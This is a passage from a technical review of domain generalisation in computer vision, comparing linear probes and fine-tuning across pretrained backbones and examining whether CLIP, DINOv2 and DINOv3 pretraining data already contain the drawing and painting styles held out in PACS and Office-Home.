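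The test most like PACS used DomainNet, training on sketches and testing on photographs, clipart and paintings. Fine-tuning scored 55.5%, a probe 79.7%, and the two combined 80.7%. Distortion may not explain the whole 24-point gap between fine-tuning and the probe, because fine-tuning was also five points worse on new sketches. With only about 20,000 training images, the fine-tuned model may have overfitted.

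Direct measurements of the features support the theory less strongly than the accuracies do. On a dataset of animal types, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of image by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The familiar images' features moved farther, as the theory predicts, but only by 13%.

Kumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can outperform linear probing when the pretrained features are weaker, as with the first version of MoCo, or when the test images barely differ from the training images. A low probe score may therefore mean that the features lack the necessary information, or that they contain it in a form that a probe trained on the source styles doesn't capture.

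*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates these possibilities by training a second probe on labelled images from the target domain. This probe's accuracy is the upper limit for a linear classifier on those features, and the source-trained probe falls short of it because its boundaries don't carry over. In the paper's adaptation experiments, contrastive pretraining raised this upper limit by about 14 points.

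### Results on PACS and Office-Home

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu and colleagues ran both procedures with several sets of pretrained weights. MoCo-v3 is the version of MoCo for vision transformers. These are domain averages from leave-one-domain-out evaluation:

| Backbone | Pretraining | Office-Home, probe | Office-Home, fine-tuned | PACS, probe | PACS, fine-tuned |
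| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | Supervised | 62.3 | 58.5 | 66.7 | 79.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 67.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 85.3 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo | 29.4 | 52.2 | 48.3 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 | 43.4 | 57.3 | 61.4 | 84.1 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 11.8 | 34.2 | 36.2 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR-v2 | 7.5 | 53.8 | 25.5 | 78.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 74.1 | 73.5 | 69.5 | 86.4 |
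| ViT-B/16 | MoCo-v3 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 85.8 |

After fine-tuning, MoCo-v2 nearly matches supervised weights on PACS, trailing by 1.2 points in these runs, but it trails by 8.2 points on Office-Home. Against the usual DomainBed figures of 85.5% for PACS and 66.5% for Office-Home, the gaps are 1.4 and 9.2 points.

The number of classes probably explains the larger gap on Office-Home better than style does. MoCo-v2 trails supervised weights by 7.1 points on Real-World, which consists of photographs like those it was pretrained on, but by only 5.9 on Clipart. Office-Home has far more classes than PACS and far fewer images of each, so it helps more if the backbone has already learned to tell similar objects apart, as it does when trained on ImageNet's labels.

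On PACS, a probe on MoCo-v2 features classifies 32.7% of sketches correctly. The fine-tuned network classifies 76.7% correctly, almost the same as with supervised weights (77.1%). Since no sketches appear in training, fine-tuning on photographs, paintings and cartoons must have made the features more useful for sketches too. This is the opposite of what happened in Kumar and colleagues' DomainNet experiment, so the risk that fine-tuning will distort the features is no reason to prefer probes on PACS with these backbones.

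### Why the SimCLR scores look wrong

The probe on SimCLR-v2 features scored 20.8% on PACS sketches, the same as labelling every sketch "horse". On photographs it scored 32.5%, compared with 26% for labelling every image "person". But fine-tuning from these weights reached 78.2% on average, so the weights contain plenty of useful information.

The older SimCLR scored only 52.0% on paintings, even after fine-tuning. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports 74.3% for SimCLR with paintings as the unseen PACS style. It also reports an average of 65.1% for SimCLR across twelve Office-Home transfers, almost twice the 34.2% that Yu and colleagues got with three source domains. The two sets of experiments aren't matched, but differences this large suggest that the low scores come from a fault in training rather than a weakness of SimCLR.

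One possible cause is that the images were on a different numerical scale from those used in pretraining. A frozen backbone can't adjust to this the way a fine-tuned one can. Another possible cause is the learning rate, since DomainBed's range suits fine-tuning and a probe on features with small values may need much larger steps. If the learning rate was the problem, it may also have lowered the MoCo probe scores.

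### How far each domain is from ImageNet

Yu and colleagues suspected that supervised ImageNet weights give away information about the test domains. To check, they measured the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) between each domain and ImageNet. FID passes both sets of images through a pretrained network and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the features:

$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

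The distances below are from the conference version of *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. The other columns give the probe's accuracy minus fine-tuning accuracy, both with a ResNet-50.

| Domain | Distance from ImageNet | Supervised, probe minus fine-tuned | MoCo-v2, probe minus fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office-Home: Real-World | 57.0 | +4.0 | −11.9 |
| Office-Home: Art | 62.2 | +2.9 | −8.1 |
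| Office-Home: Product | 78.3 | +3.8 | −15.9 |
| Office-Home: Clipart | 92.3 | −0.8 | −19.9 |
| PACS: Photo | 103.8 | +0.3 | −3.5 |
| PACS: Art painting | 128.1 | −14.3 | −14.8 |
| PACS: Cartoon | 148.5 | −26.6 | −28.5 |
| PACS: Sketch | 209.7 | −31.2 | −44.0 |

With supervised weights, the probe does best on the domains closest to ImageNet. Across the eight domains, the rank correlation between distance from ImageNet and the probe's advantage is −0.95.

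However, FID doesn't measure style alone. By FID, PACS photographs are farther from ImageNet than Office-Home clipart is. PACS has only seven kinds of object and ImageNet has a thousand, so the subject matter must contribute to the distance. FID also tends to be larger when one of the collections is small.

### Do self-supervised weights leak less?

Yu and colleagues recommend comparing domain generalisation methods using self-supervised or random starting weights. They argue that a probe relies more on the pretrained features than fine-tuning does. If a probe does as well as fine-tuning, most of the accuracy must come from pretraining, which suggests that the weights contain information about the test domain. Probes beat fine-tuning in several domains with supervised weights but almost never with self-supervised ones, so Yu and colleagues conclude that self-supervised weights carry less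 risk of leakage.

This is plausible for class labels. Supervised pretraining teaches a network which ImageNet photographs show backpacks, and backpacks are also an Office-Home class. MoCo-v2 trains on the same photographs without the labels, so its domain contamination is identical. Accordingly, in the table above, the probe's disadvantage within PACS grows with distance from ImageNet in the same order for MoCo-v2 as for supervised weights. Within Office-Home, the rank correlation is −0.8 for both. If this pattern is evidence of leakage from supervised weights, the same is true for MoCo-v2.

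A low linear-probe score may only mean that the classes aren't linearly separable. Suppose dogs occupy two opposite corners of a square in feature space and horses the other two. No straight line separates them, so a linear probe fails even though the features distinguish the animals perfectly. Fine-tuning could soon rearrange the features, but the crucial information would have come from pretraining. If a second probe trained on labelled sketches scored high, it would show that the sketches are linearly separable and that only the boundaries learned from the source styles fail.

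Training from scratch gives a more direct measure of what pretraining contributes. Yu and colleagues did this on DomainNet and NICO++, the only datasets they considered large enough. On NICO++, which consists of photographs, a ResNet-50 averaged 49.1% from random weights, 71.1% from MoCo-v2 weights and 76.1% from supervised weights. MoCo-v2 pretraining therefore added 22 points, compared with 27 for supervised pretraining. The network trained from scratch had six times as many training steps, so its lower score is unlikely to be due to a lack of training. Self-supervised weights still bring in a great deal of outside information, though a little less than supervised ones.

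The vision transformer results on PACS are another problem for the argument. The supervised ViT-B/16 scores 69.5% with a probe and 86.4% with fine-tuning, while the MoCo-v3 version scores 69.4% and 85.8%. By the probe test, the two sets of weights leak equally little on PACS, even though one was trained with labels.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) mention the recommendation to avoid strong pretrained weights but study CLIP, which they consider more realistic. Yu and colleagues would partly agree, since they recommend the strongest available weights when the aim is high accuracy on the test domain rather than a fair comparison of methods.

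### How the rankings changed

Yu and colleagues reran ten methods with MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3 weights on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, NICO++ and DomainNet. The last column gives each method's rank by its average over all five datasets with supervised ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3 weights, in that order. Fishr trains the network so that its gradients vary by similar amounts in every source domain.

| Method | PACS, supervised | PACS, MoCo-v2 | PACS, MoCo-v3 | Office-Home, supervised | Office-Home, MoCo-v2 | Office-Home, MoCo-v3 | Overall ranks |
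| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 85.5 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 66.5 | 57.3 | 68.0 | 6, 6, 5 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 86.2 | 88.1 | 70.6 | 62.6 | 71.4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| RSC | 85.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 67.9 | 7, 2, 2 |
| GroupDRO | 84.4 | 83.0 | 85.6 | 66.0 | 57.4 | 68.0 | 8, 10, 8 |
| Fishr | 85.5 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 67.8 | 58.7 | 67.7 | 3, 8, 6 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 84.0 | 86.7 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 67.8 | 2, 3, 3 |
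| MMD | 84.6 | 84.3 | 86.4 | 66.3 | 57.6 | 67.2 | 10, 5, 10 |
| SagNet | 86.3 | 82.5 | 85.6 | 68.1 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 4, 9, 9 |
| IRM | 83.5 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 64.3 | 57.9 | 68.2 | 9, 7, 7 |
| Mixup | 84.6 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 68.1 | 60.5 | 70.0 | 5, 4, 4 |

SWAD's weight averaging beats ERM on both datasets with all three sets of weights, by 2.1 to 2.6 points on PACS and 3.4 to 5.3 on Office-Home. Yu and colleagues write that SWAD also ranks first when training from scratch. It does on DomainNet, but Mixup scores higher on NICO++ (58.8% to 55.3%) and slightly higher on the average of the two datasets.

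RSC's rise from seventh to second is less impressive with MoCo-v3, where only 0.4 points separate second and seventh place and RSC leads ERM by 0.2. Its 2.2-point lead over ERM with MoCo-v2 is more convincing. SagNet's fall from fourth to ninth with MoCo-v2 is partly due to an error in the leaderboard, which lists its Office-Home average as 59.2%. Its accuracies on the four domains actually average 61.2%, which would put it seventh.

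The leaderboards also differ in more than their pretrained weights. Most of the supervised results come from earlier papers, while Yu and colleagues ran the new ones with fewer trials and a different learning-rate schedule. Rerunning a method can change its rank even when the pretraining stays the same. In *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), new runs with supervised weights gave ERM 67.1% on Office-Home instead of 66.5%, and CORAL 67.3% instead of 68.7%, which reduced CORAL's lead from 2.2 points to 0.2.

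To support their recommendation, Yu and colleagues compared each ranking with the one from training from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.261 for supervised weights, 0.576 for MoCo-v2 and 0.600 for MoCo-v3. They took this as a sign that self-supervised weights are a better substitute for random weights than supervised weights are.

With ten methods, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the three does. Correcting SagNet's score lowers the MoCo-v2 figure to about 0.50. The correlations also relate averages over five datasets to a from-scratch average over two. On those two datasets alone, the correlation is 0.49 for MoCo-v2 and still 0.26 for supervised weights. Ten methods are too few to show whether the difference is real.

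### DINOv2 and DINOv3

In the DINO family, a network learns to match its output for one view of an image to the output of a slowly changing copy of itself for another view. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from image collections far larger than ImageNet. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tests linear probes on both with leave-one-domain-out evaluation on PACS. The table compares these probes with Yu and colleagues' probes and with CLIP, using only "base" vision transformers, which have about 86 million weights.

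| Pretraining | Photo | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 88.6 | 76.3 | 64.9 | 48.2 | 69.5 |
| MoCo-v3 | 94.2 | 75.2 | 61.5 | 46.9 | 69.4 |
| DINOv2 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 87.3 | 93.8 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 94.6 | 97.5 | 93.6 | 91.3 |
| CLIP | 99.7 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 90.9 | 96.7 |

Without fine-tuning, DINOv3 classifies sketches about twice as accurately as MoCo-v3, a gap of 47 points. Some of the gap may come from the probes, because the newer study used a standard logistic regression solver instead of DomainBed's training procedure. But better probes are unlikely to explain all of it. A classifier trained on self-supervised features from other styles can work on sketches too.

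DINOv3 scores an unexpectedly low 79.6% on photographs, usually the easiest PACS domain. On the other three domains it averages 95.2%, compared with 93.2% for DINOv2 and 95.7% for CLIP. It beats DINOv2 by 6.3 points on sketches, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports a similar gain of about six points on ImageNet-Sketch.

A second experiment suggests that the photographs remain largely recognisable in DINOv3's features. The probe received an encoded description of each image's style, such as "a pencil sketch", along with the image features. If $z$ is an image's features and $m$ the encoded description, the score for class $k$ is

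$$w_k\cdot z+u_k\cdot m+b_k.$$

Since $m$ is the same for every image in a domain, it can only add a constant to each class's score there. Training with $m$ can also change $w_k$, because the probe no longer has to fit all the styles with one set of constants. Accuracy on photographs rose from 79.6% to 90.8% when the probe was trained this way, so at least half of the original errors seem to come from the probe rather than from missing information. The method requires knowing the style of the test images, which ordinary domain generalisation doesn't allow.

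Larger backbones usually score higher. DINOv2 averages 87.6% with the small backbone, 93.8% with the base and 96.1% with the large, while DINOv3 averages 91.7%, 91.3% and 95.4% for the same sizes. CLIP's large model reaches 98.6%. The paper's summary also lists a "small" CLIP model at 95.0%, but this is a ViT-B/32, with about four times as many weights as the small DINO models.

*When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) compares the original DINO with DINOv2 and CLIP on a harder task, in which some classes have no labels and the model has to discover them. With base-sized transformers, its method scored 73.3% on PACS with DINO, 87.7% with DINOv2 and 90.1% with CLIP. These aren't ordinary classification accuracies, but CLIP also scored higher than DINOv2 in the probe experiments.

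Masked autoencoders seem to benefit more from fine-tuning than contrastive methods do. DiMAE, a masked autoencoder by Yang and colleagues, beat the contrastive methods on PACS by only 0.2 points with a probe trained on 5% of the labels, but by 16.2 points after fine-tuning on 10%. But its ImageNet starting weights may have helped more in fine-tuning than in probing.

Office-Home would be a harder test for DINOv2 and DINOv3, since MoCo-v2 fell much further behind there than on PACS. The probes in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cover only the seven classes in PACS, so we can't tell from them whether the features would separate Office-Home's 65 classes across styles.

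### Moving a probe between two drawing styles

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) tested DINOv3 on computer-drawn scenes in two styles, an underwater world and a Western one, with everything except the style controlled. Each style has 10,000 scenes, and each scene contains four people and two animals, whose positions are set by the same list of numbers in both styles. They froze a base-sized DINOv3, trained a linear probe to predict the positions in one style, and tested it on the other.

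These figures are correlations between predicted and true positions, not classification accuracies. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

| Weights | Same style | Other style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Pretraining adds about 0.4 to the correlation in both columns, and Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that its contribution is style-invariant. Proportionally, though, DINOv3's correlation falls by 29% when the style changes, compared with 55% for random weights. The pretrained features transfer better, but much of what the probe learned is specific to one style. The animals' positions transferred best, with an average correlation of about 0.76, compared with near zero or below for random weights.

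A correlation of 0.65 also makes the transfer look better than it is. Correlation ignores scale, so a probe that halved every distance could still score 1. Kutluozen and colleagues used half the scenes in the new style to rescale the predictions. The rescaled predictions explained 16% of the variation in position in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other, compared with 82% within a style. With random weights, they explained 1% and 2% across styles. The researchers had also centred each style's features separately, which requires images in the new style, as unsupervised domain adaptation does.

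The size of the advantage over random weights depends on how the probe is trained. The main results use a fixed penalty on large probe weights, which handicaps random features because their values vary less. When cross-validation chose the penalty instead, DINOv3's advantage within a style fell from about 0.41 to 0.22. Its advantage across styles was larger.

The random-weight results illustrate the paper's main argument that a successful probe doesn't show that a quantity is important in the features, because a linear probe can predict almost any smooth quantity from a large enough collection of random nonlinear features. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also predicted the features from the positions. The positions explained 18% of the variation in one set of DINOv3 features, compared with 2% for random weights. A probe recovered a larger share of the position information from the large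 DINOv3 than from the small one (0.914 compared with 0.855), but the positions explained a smaller share of the variation in the large model's features (0.169 compared with 0.257).

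## Have large pretrained models already seen the test styles?

In linear probes on PACS, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 classify sketches about twice as accurately as backbones pretrained on ImageNet. One possible reason is that their pretraining data already contained sketches. There is good evidence of this for CLIP, whose training data include millions of drawings and paintings. Leaving these out cuts its accuracy on such images by more than half. DINOv2 and DINOv3 probably trained on many artworks too, but the published descriptions of their data don't give the proportion of artworks.

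### Duplicates and domain contamination

Duplication occurs when a test image, such as a sketched horse from PACS, is also in the pretraining data. Domain contamination is broader and can occur without any shared images. If the pretraining data contain thousands of other sketches, the model can learn how sketches depict horses before anyone trains it on PACS. Holding out Sketch then no longer tests the model on a new style.

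Duplicates are fairly easy to remove, since a program can search for near-identical images. Removing a style is harder, because someone has to define it and then find every example among hundreds of millions of unsorted images.

### What captions add

CLIP trains one network to turn images into vectors and another to do the same for text. It uses a contrastive loss like SimCLR's, but matches each image with its caption instead of a second altered copy of the image, and treats the other captions in the batch as negatives. A second loss matches each caption with its image, treating the other images in the batch as negatives.

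This training allows zero-shot classification, in which the researcher compares each image with the class names, written as sentences such as "a photo of a dog".

Captions also link images of the same object across styles. A photographed dog and a cartoon dog look very different, but both captions are likely to contain the word "dog", so training pulls the two images towards similar text and therefore towards each other. Self-supervised methods such as DINOv2 match views of a single image, so nothing in their training directly links the two dogs. A drawing in the pretraining data may therefore help CLIP more than it helps DINOv2. Captions act as rough class labels too, like ImageNet's labels for supervised backbones, but they cover many styles.

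### How many drawings and paintings CLIP trains on

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings comes from training on drawings. The study uses LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images often used to train CLIP models. Removing near-duplicates within the collection left about 200 million images, known as LAION-200M.

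The images were sorted mainly by texture. An image that preserves fine-grained texture counts as natural, even if it has a watermark or is a high-quality computer rendering. An image with flat or simplified textures, such as a typical sketch, painting or cartoon, counts as a rendition. The remaining images, such as one of a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, are ambiguous.

One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images in this way. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93%. The team then used 13,000 of the labelled images to train one classifier to pick out natural images and another to pick out renditions. They set both so strictly that 98% of the images each one picked from a validation set were correct. As a result, the rendition classifier found only 35% of the renditions in that set.

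By this strict count, renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, or about 16 million images, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. With less strict settings, the shares are 13.9% and 1.2%. Even 13.9% is probably too low for LAION, because 26% of the hand-labelled images (4,978 of 19,000) were renditions.

These numbers help explain why CLIP still generalised well in an earlier study, after some of the same researchers had removed LAION images that closely resembled those in several ImageNet test sets. By the strict count, at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images were renditions, so CLIP had still trained on about 12 million drawings, paintings and similar images. Contamination could therefore still be the main explanation for CLIP's performance, though the earlier result had seemed to rule this out.

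ImageNet's training set also contains some images that aren't natural, about 5,000 or 0.4% of the total. To test whether these affect accuracy, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on subsets of ImageNet filtered for natural images and on unfiltered subsets of similar sizes. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the two, including on renditions.

### Training CLIP on natural images only

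Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used the strict classifiers to build two training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. They trained separate CLIP ViT-B/32 models from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other sets of the same size, then tested them on ImageNet and DomainNet test sets.

They also filtered the test sets, because some images don't match the style their domain is named for. They checked 1,000 images from each of DomainNet's Painting and Real domains and found 101 natural images in Painting and 111 renditions in Real. The table gives average accuracies over five natural test sets and seven rendition sets.

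| Training data (57 million images) | Natural, filtered tests | Renditions, filtered tests | Renditions, original tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% | 22.0% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% | 40.5% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% | 41.5% |

A model trained only on natural images is 55% less accurate on renditions than one trained on the random sample, though it is slightly more accurate on natural images. The two training sets are the same size, so a shortage of data can't explain the drop. The pattern also holds for smaller training sets, down to 4 million images. At each size, the model trained on natural images is about 0.4 times as accurate as the one trained on a random sample on most of the filtered rendition tests.

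LAION-Natural also excludes ambiguous images, so comparing it with the random sample doesn't isolate the effect of renditions. The mixed sets isolate it better. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raises accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowers accuracy on natural images by less than a point. The researchers didn't balance the kinds of object in the two collections, so some of the gain could come from objects that are common in drawings and rare in LAION-Natural, though this seems unlikely to explain most of it.

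The 17.8% is still far above chance, because the tests have between 200 and about 1,000 classes. Natural images teach CLIP something about drawings. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to fixed sets of natural images, models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. But a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of extra natural images.

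The best mix of renditions and natural images is less clear. The paper's text puts the ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, but the caption of the corresponding plot puts it between 1:1 and 3:1, so the two ranges share only 1:1.

These experiments don't include PACS or Office-Home. Most PACS paintings, cartoons and sketches would count as renditions, so contamination very likely raises CLIP's scores on PACS too. The effect could differ in size, because PACS's seven classes are much easier to tell apart than several hundred.

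### CLIP on PACS and Office-Home

In their study of large-scale pretraining, Teterwak and colleagues measured how much domain generalisation methods improve CLIP. They used a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, pretrained on LAION-400M. The last row below shows a reference model trained on 80% of the images from every domain, including the test domain.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home |
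| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 97.0% | 85.4% |
| ERM | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 88.4% | 75.5% |
| SWAD | 92.4% | 81.8% |
| MIRO | 96.4% | 85.8% |
| CLIPood | 96.8% | 88.3% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 97.2% | 87.9% |
| Trained on all domains | 97.2% | 86.2% |

During training, MIRO keeps the network's features close to those of the original CLIP. CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and uses CLIP's text encoder in its loss.

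On PACS, zero-shot CLIP is only 0.2 points below the model trained on all four domains, so there is almost no gap for domain generalisation to close. Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) on three styles lowers CLIP's accuracy by 11.8 points, to about the level of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. Accuracy falls most on sketches, from 91.6% to 74.0%, and then on paintings, from 97.8% to 83.0%. CLIP already had the features needed for the held-out style, and fine-tuning damaged them.

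Part of that damage may come from the training settings, because Teterwak and colleagues used recommended or default values instead of searching for the best ones. A lower learning rate might have preserved more of CLIP's accuracy. Kumar and colleagues proposed training a linear probe before fine-tuning, but this recovers only 3.2 points on PACS and half a point on Office-Home.

Methods that keep the network close to CLIP do much better, but on PACS they mostly just preserve CLIP's accuracy. In an image-by-image count over 9,686 PACS images, CLIPood corrected 132 of zero-shot CLIP's 371 mistakes but misclassified 194 images that zero-shot CLIP had got right. Office-Home leaves more room for improvement, and CLIPood gains 2.9 points over zero-shot classification there.

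The same study also shows that a network learns little from the source images without pretraining. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights with weight averaging reached 36.3% on PACS and 17.2% on Office-Home. CLIP with the same averaging method reached 94.3% and 82.0%, although it also uses a different type of network.

### The alignment score

Teterwak and colleagues first tried to predict which test images a fine-tuned model would get right from their similarity to pretraining images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in LAION-400M, using the cosine similarity of CLIP features. Some of these neighbours were exact duplicates. They also report that held-out PACS domains were closer to their LAION neighbours than to the source domains. This comparison is uneven, however, because they had selected the LAION images for their similarity to the test images.

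Similarity to a pretraining image predicted accuracy only weakly. On PACS, accuracy was 97.2% for the more similar test images and 95.6% for the rest. On Office-Home, it was 86.8% for the more similar images and 78.3% for the rest.

They got much better predictions from what they call the alignment score. If $f_I$ is CLIP's image encoder and $f_T$ its text encoder, the score of an image $x$ with class name $c$ is

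$$\cos\big(f_I(x),\,f_T(\text{“a photo of a } c\text{”})\big),$$

calculated before any fine-tuning. They discarded images with scores below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the picture often contained the class name in writing. They then split the rest at 0.21, a threshold they describe as somewhat subjective. Images above it are "in-pretraining" and those below it "out-of-pretraining".

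Those names suggest more than the score can show. The researchers make no assumption about why an image aligns well or badly with its class name. A low score doesn't mean the image's style was missing from the pretraining data. The object may be small, which was associated with lower scores on PACS and Office-Home. The class name may be vague, or the sentence may fit badly because it says "a photo" even when the picture is a sketch.

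The score is also closely related to zero-shot accuracy. If a picture of a mug scores 0.19 for "mug" and 0.22 for "bottle", it falls on the poorly aligned side of the split, and zero-shot CLIP misclassifies it. The poorly aligned side therefore tends to contain images that were already hard for CLIP, so lower accuracy on them is expected.

### Do methods fail on poorly aligned images?

These are the accuracies for the two parts. For the DINOv2 row, Teterwak and colleagues kept the split based on CLIP but fine-tuned a different backbone.

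| Method | PACS, well aligned | PACS, poorly aligned | Office-Home, well aligned | Office-Home, poorly aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 98.5% | 81.4% | 88.9% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 87.1% | 76.9% | 78.1% | 42.9% |
| CLIPood | 97.7% | 87.2% | 90.9% | 63.9% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 98.1% | 87.8% | 90.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with DINOv2 | 97.1% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 58.9% |
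| Trained on all domains | 97.8% | 92.9% | 88.5% | 61.9% |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and fail to learn new, general ones from the source images. Results on Office-Home give a reason to doubt this. CLIPood's accuracy is 27.0 points lower on poorly aligned images, but the reference model's accuracy is also 26.6 points lower. The reference model was trained on all domains, so style shift can't explain its drop. Most of CLIPood's drop may therefore have the same cause.

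CLIPood scores two points higher than the reference model on the poorly aligned part, but this is weak evidence that it is the better model. The researchers tested the methods on whole domains and the reference model on a fifth of each. The reported accuracies for poorly aligned Real-World images are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests that there are about 150 such images and that the reference model was tested on about 30 of them. An accuracy of 60% on 30 images has a standard error of nine points. The reference model also isn't an upper limit, since its training did little to preserve CLIP's features and it barely beats zero-shot classification on Office-Home as a whole.

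Wrong labels explain some of the difficulty. In a sample of 100 Office-Home images with scores between 0.15 and 0.20, an interval that covers most of the poorly aligned range, 12 had the wrong label, so even a perfect classifier would score about 88% when measured against these labels. The class mix probably matters too, because the marker and toy classes dominate this part of Office-Home.

The results also show that fine-tuning on the source images teaches CLIP something new. CLIPood beats zero-shot CLIP by 15.8 points on poorly aligned Office-Home images and by 2.0 points on well-aligned ones. The poorly aligned images leave more room for improvement, but CLIPood also removes a larger share of the errors on them, 30% against 18%.

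The PACS results support the original conclusion more strongly. The best method is 5.1 points below the reference on poorly aligned images, and none of the 100 images checked in the 0.15–0.20 range had a wrong label. But most of the problem is in the sketch domain, where MIRO with weight averaging scores only 60.3% on poorly aligned images, compared with at least 95% on poorly aligned photographs, paintings and cartoons.

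CLIPood trails the reference by 18.7 points on poorly aligned images, averaged over all five datasets in the study. About two thirds of that gap comes from Terra Incognita, where the shift is between camera locations. Without that dataset, the average gap is 7.6 points.

DINOv2 has nearly the same weaknesses as CLIP, even though it never trained on captions. Its accuracy is 12.1 points lower on the poorly aligned part of PACS and 28.5 points lower on that of Office-Home. Poor alignment with text can't directly cause DINOv2's errors, so either these images are hard for most models or the two pretraining sets have similar gaps. Teterwak and colleagues think similar gaps are the more likely explanation, since both sets came from the web. The label noise and the reference model's results suggest that the difficulty of the images is at least part of the answer.

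### What DINOv2 and DINOv3 trained on

DINOv2's training set has 142 million images, and its composition is partly public. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (*DINOv2*, 2023) started with a large pool of unsorted web images and retrieved those that resembled images in selected datasets. About 79% of the final set consists of ImageNet-22k (a version of ImageNet with 14 million images) and web images retrieved for their similarity to ImageNet pictures.

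One of the other selected datasets contains 397,121 images of artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The search found almost 63 million web images in the same clusters as these artworks, and DINOv2's developers kept one million, so they deliberately added images related to art. That million is 0.7% of the training set, but the share of drawings and paintings could be lower or higher. The museum also owns sculptures and ceramics, whose photographs would mostly count as natural, and the ImageNet searches may have brought in more drawings.

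Oquab and colleagues also removed web images that were too similar to those in their own evaluation datasets. PACS and Office-Home aren't among those datasets, so copies of their images could remain. ImageNet-Sketch is, but removing near-copies of its images would leave most other sketches in place. The training data overlaps with VLCS by design, because the researchers used training images from Caltech101 and Pascal VOC 2007, two of the four VLCS domains, to retrieve similar images.

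Even less is public about DINOv3's data. According to *DINOv3*, the model's makers started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They clustered these and sampled 1.7 billion for balanced coverage of visual concepts. They then added ImageNet, a collection of street photographs, and images similar to those in selected datasets, which the description of the data doesn't name. Balanced sampling may have increased the share of drawings if they are rarer on Instagram than photographs, but there is no figure for it.

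DINOv2's results are compatible with contamination having a large effect. With a linear probe trained on ImageNet, the large DINOv2 scores 59.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. A network of similar size scores 38.5% when pretrained on ImageNet-22k with iBOT, the method DINOv2 builds on. But the training procedure also improved, and the large DINOv2 learned from a bigger model, so the change in data may not explain the whole gap.

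In one comparison, Oquab and colleagues changed only the pretraining data, training the same network on ImageNet-22k, on random web images and on their own collection. None of the seven tests in that comparison uses drawings. A similar comparison in *DINOv3* has five tests, none of which uses drawings either.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to apply to self-supervised models, though they tested only CLIP. They rely on Fang and colleagues, who trained models on the same images with different losses, including SimCLR followed by fine-tuning. Models with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs were about equally robust. Training data therefore probably matter for DINOv2 too, but drawings may help it less than they help CLIP, which can connect drawings to photographs through captions.

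### Is PACS still "unseen"?

Whether a held-out PACS domain is new depends on the backbone. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already seen photographs, but it is reasonable to call paintings, cartoons and sketches unseen styles, since filtering out ImageNet's few renditions made no significant difference. CLIP has already seen all four styles, so "held out" only means that the researcher left one of them out of fine-tuning. Anyone who calls these styles unseen for DINOv2 or DINOv3 should have to provide evidence.

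Earlier exposure to the test styles doesn't matter to someone who just wants to sort sketches. A model trained on millions of drawings is a good choice for that job, and its PACS score is a fair sign of that, but the score is a poor guide to how well the model handles styles that are rare on the web.

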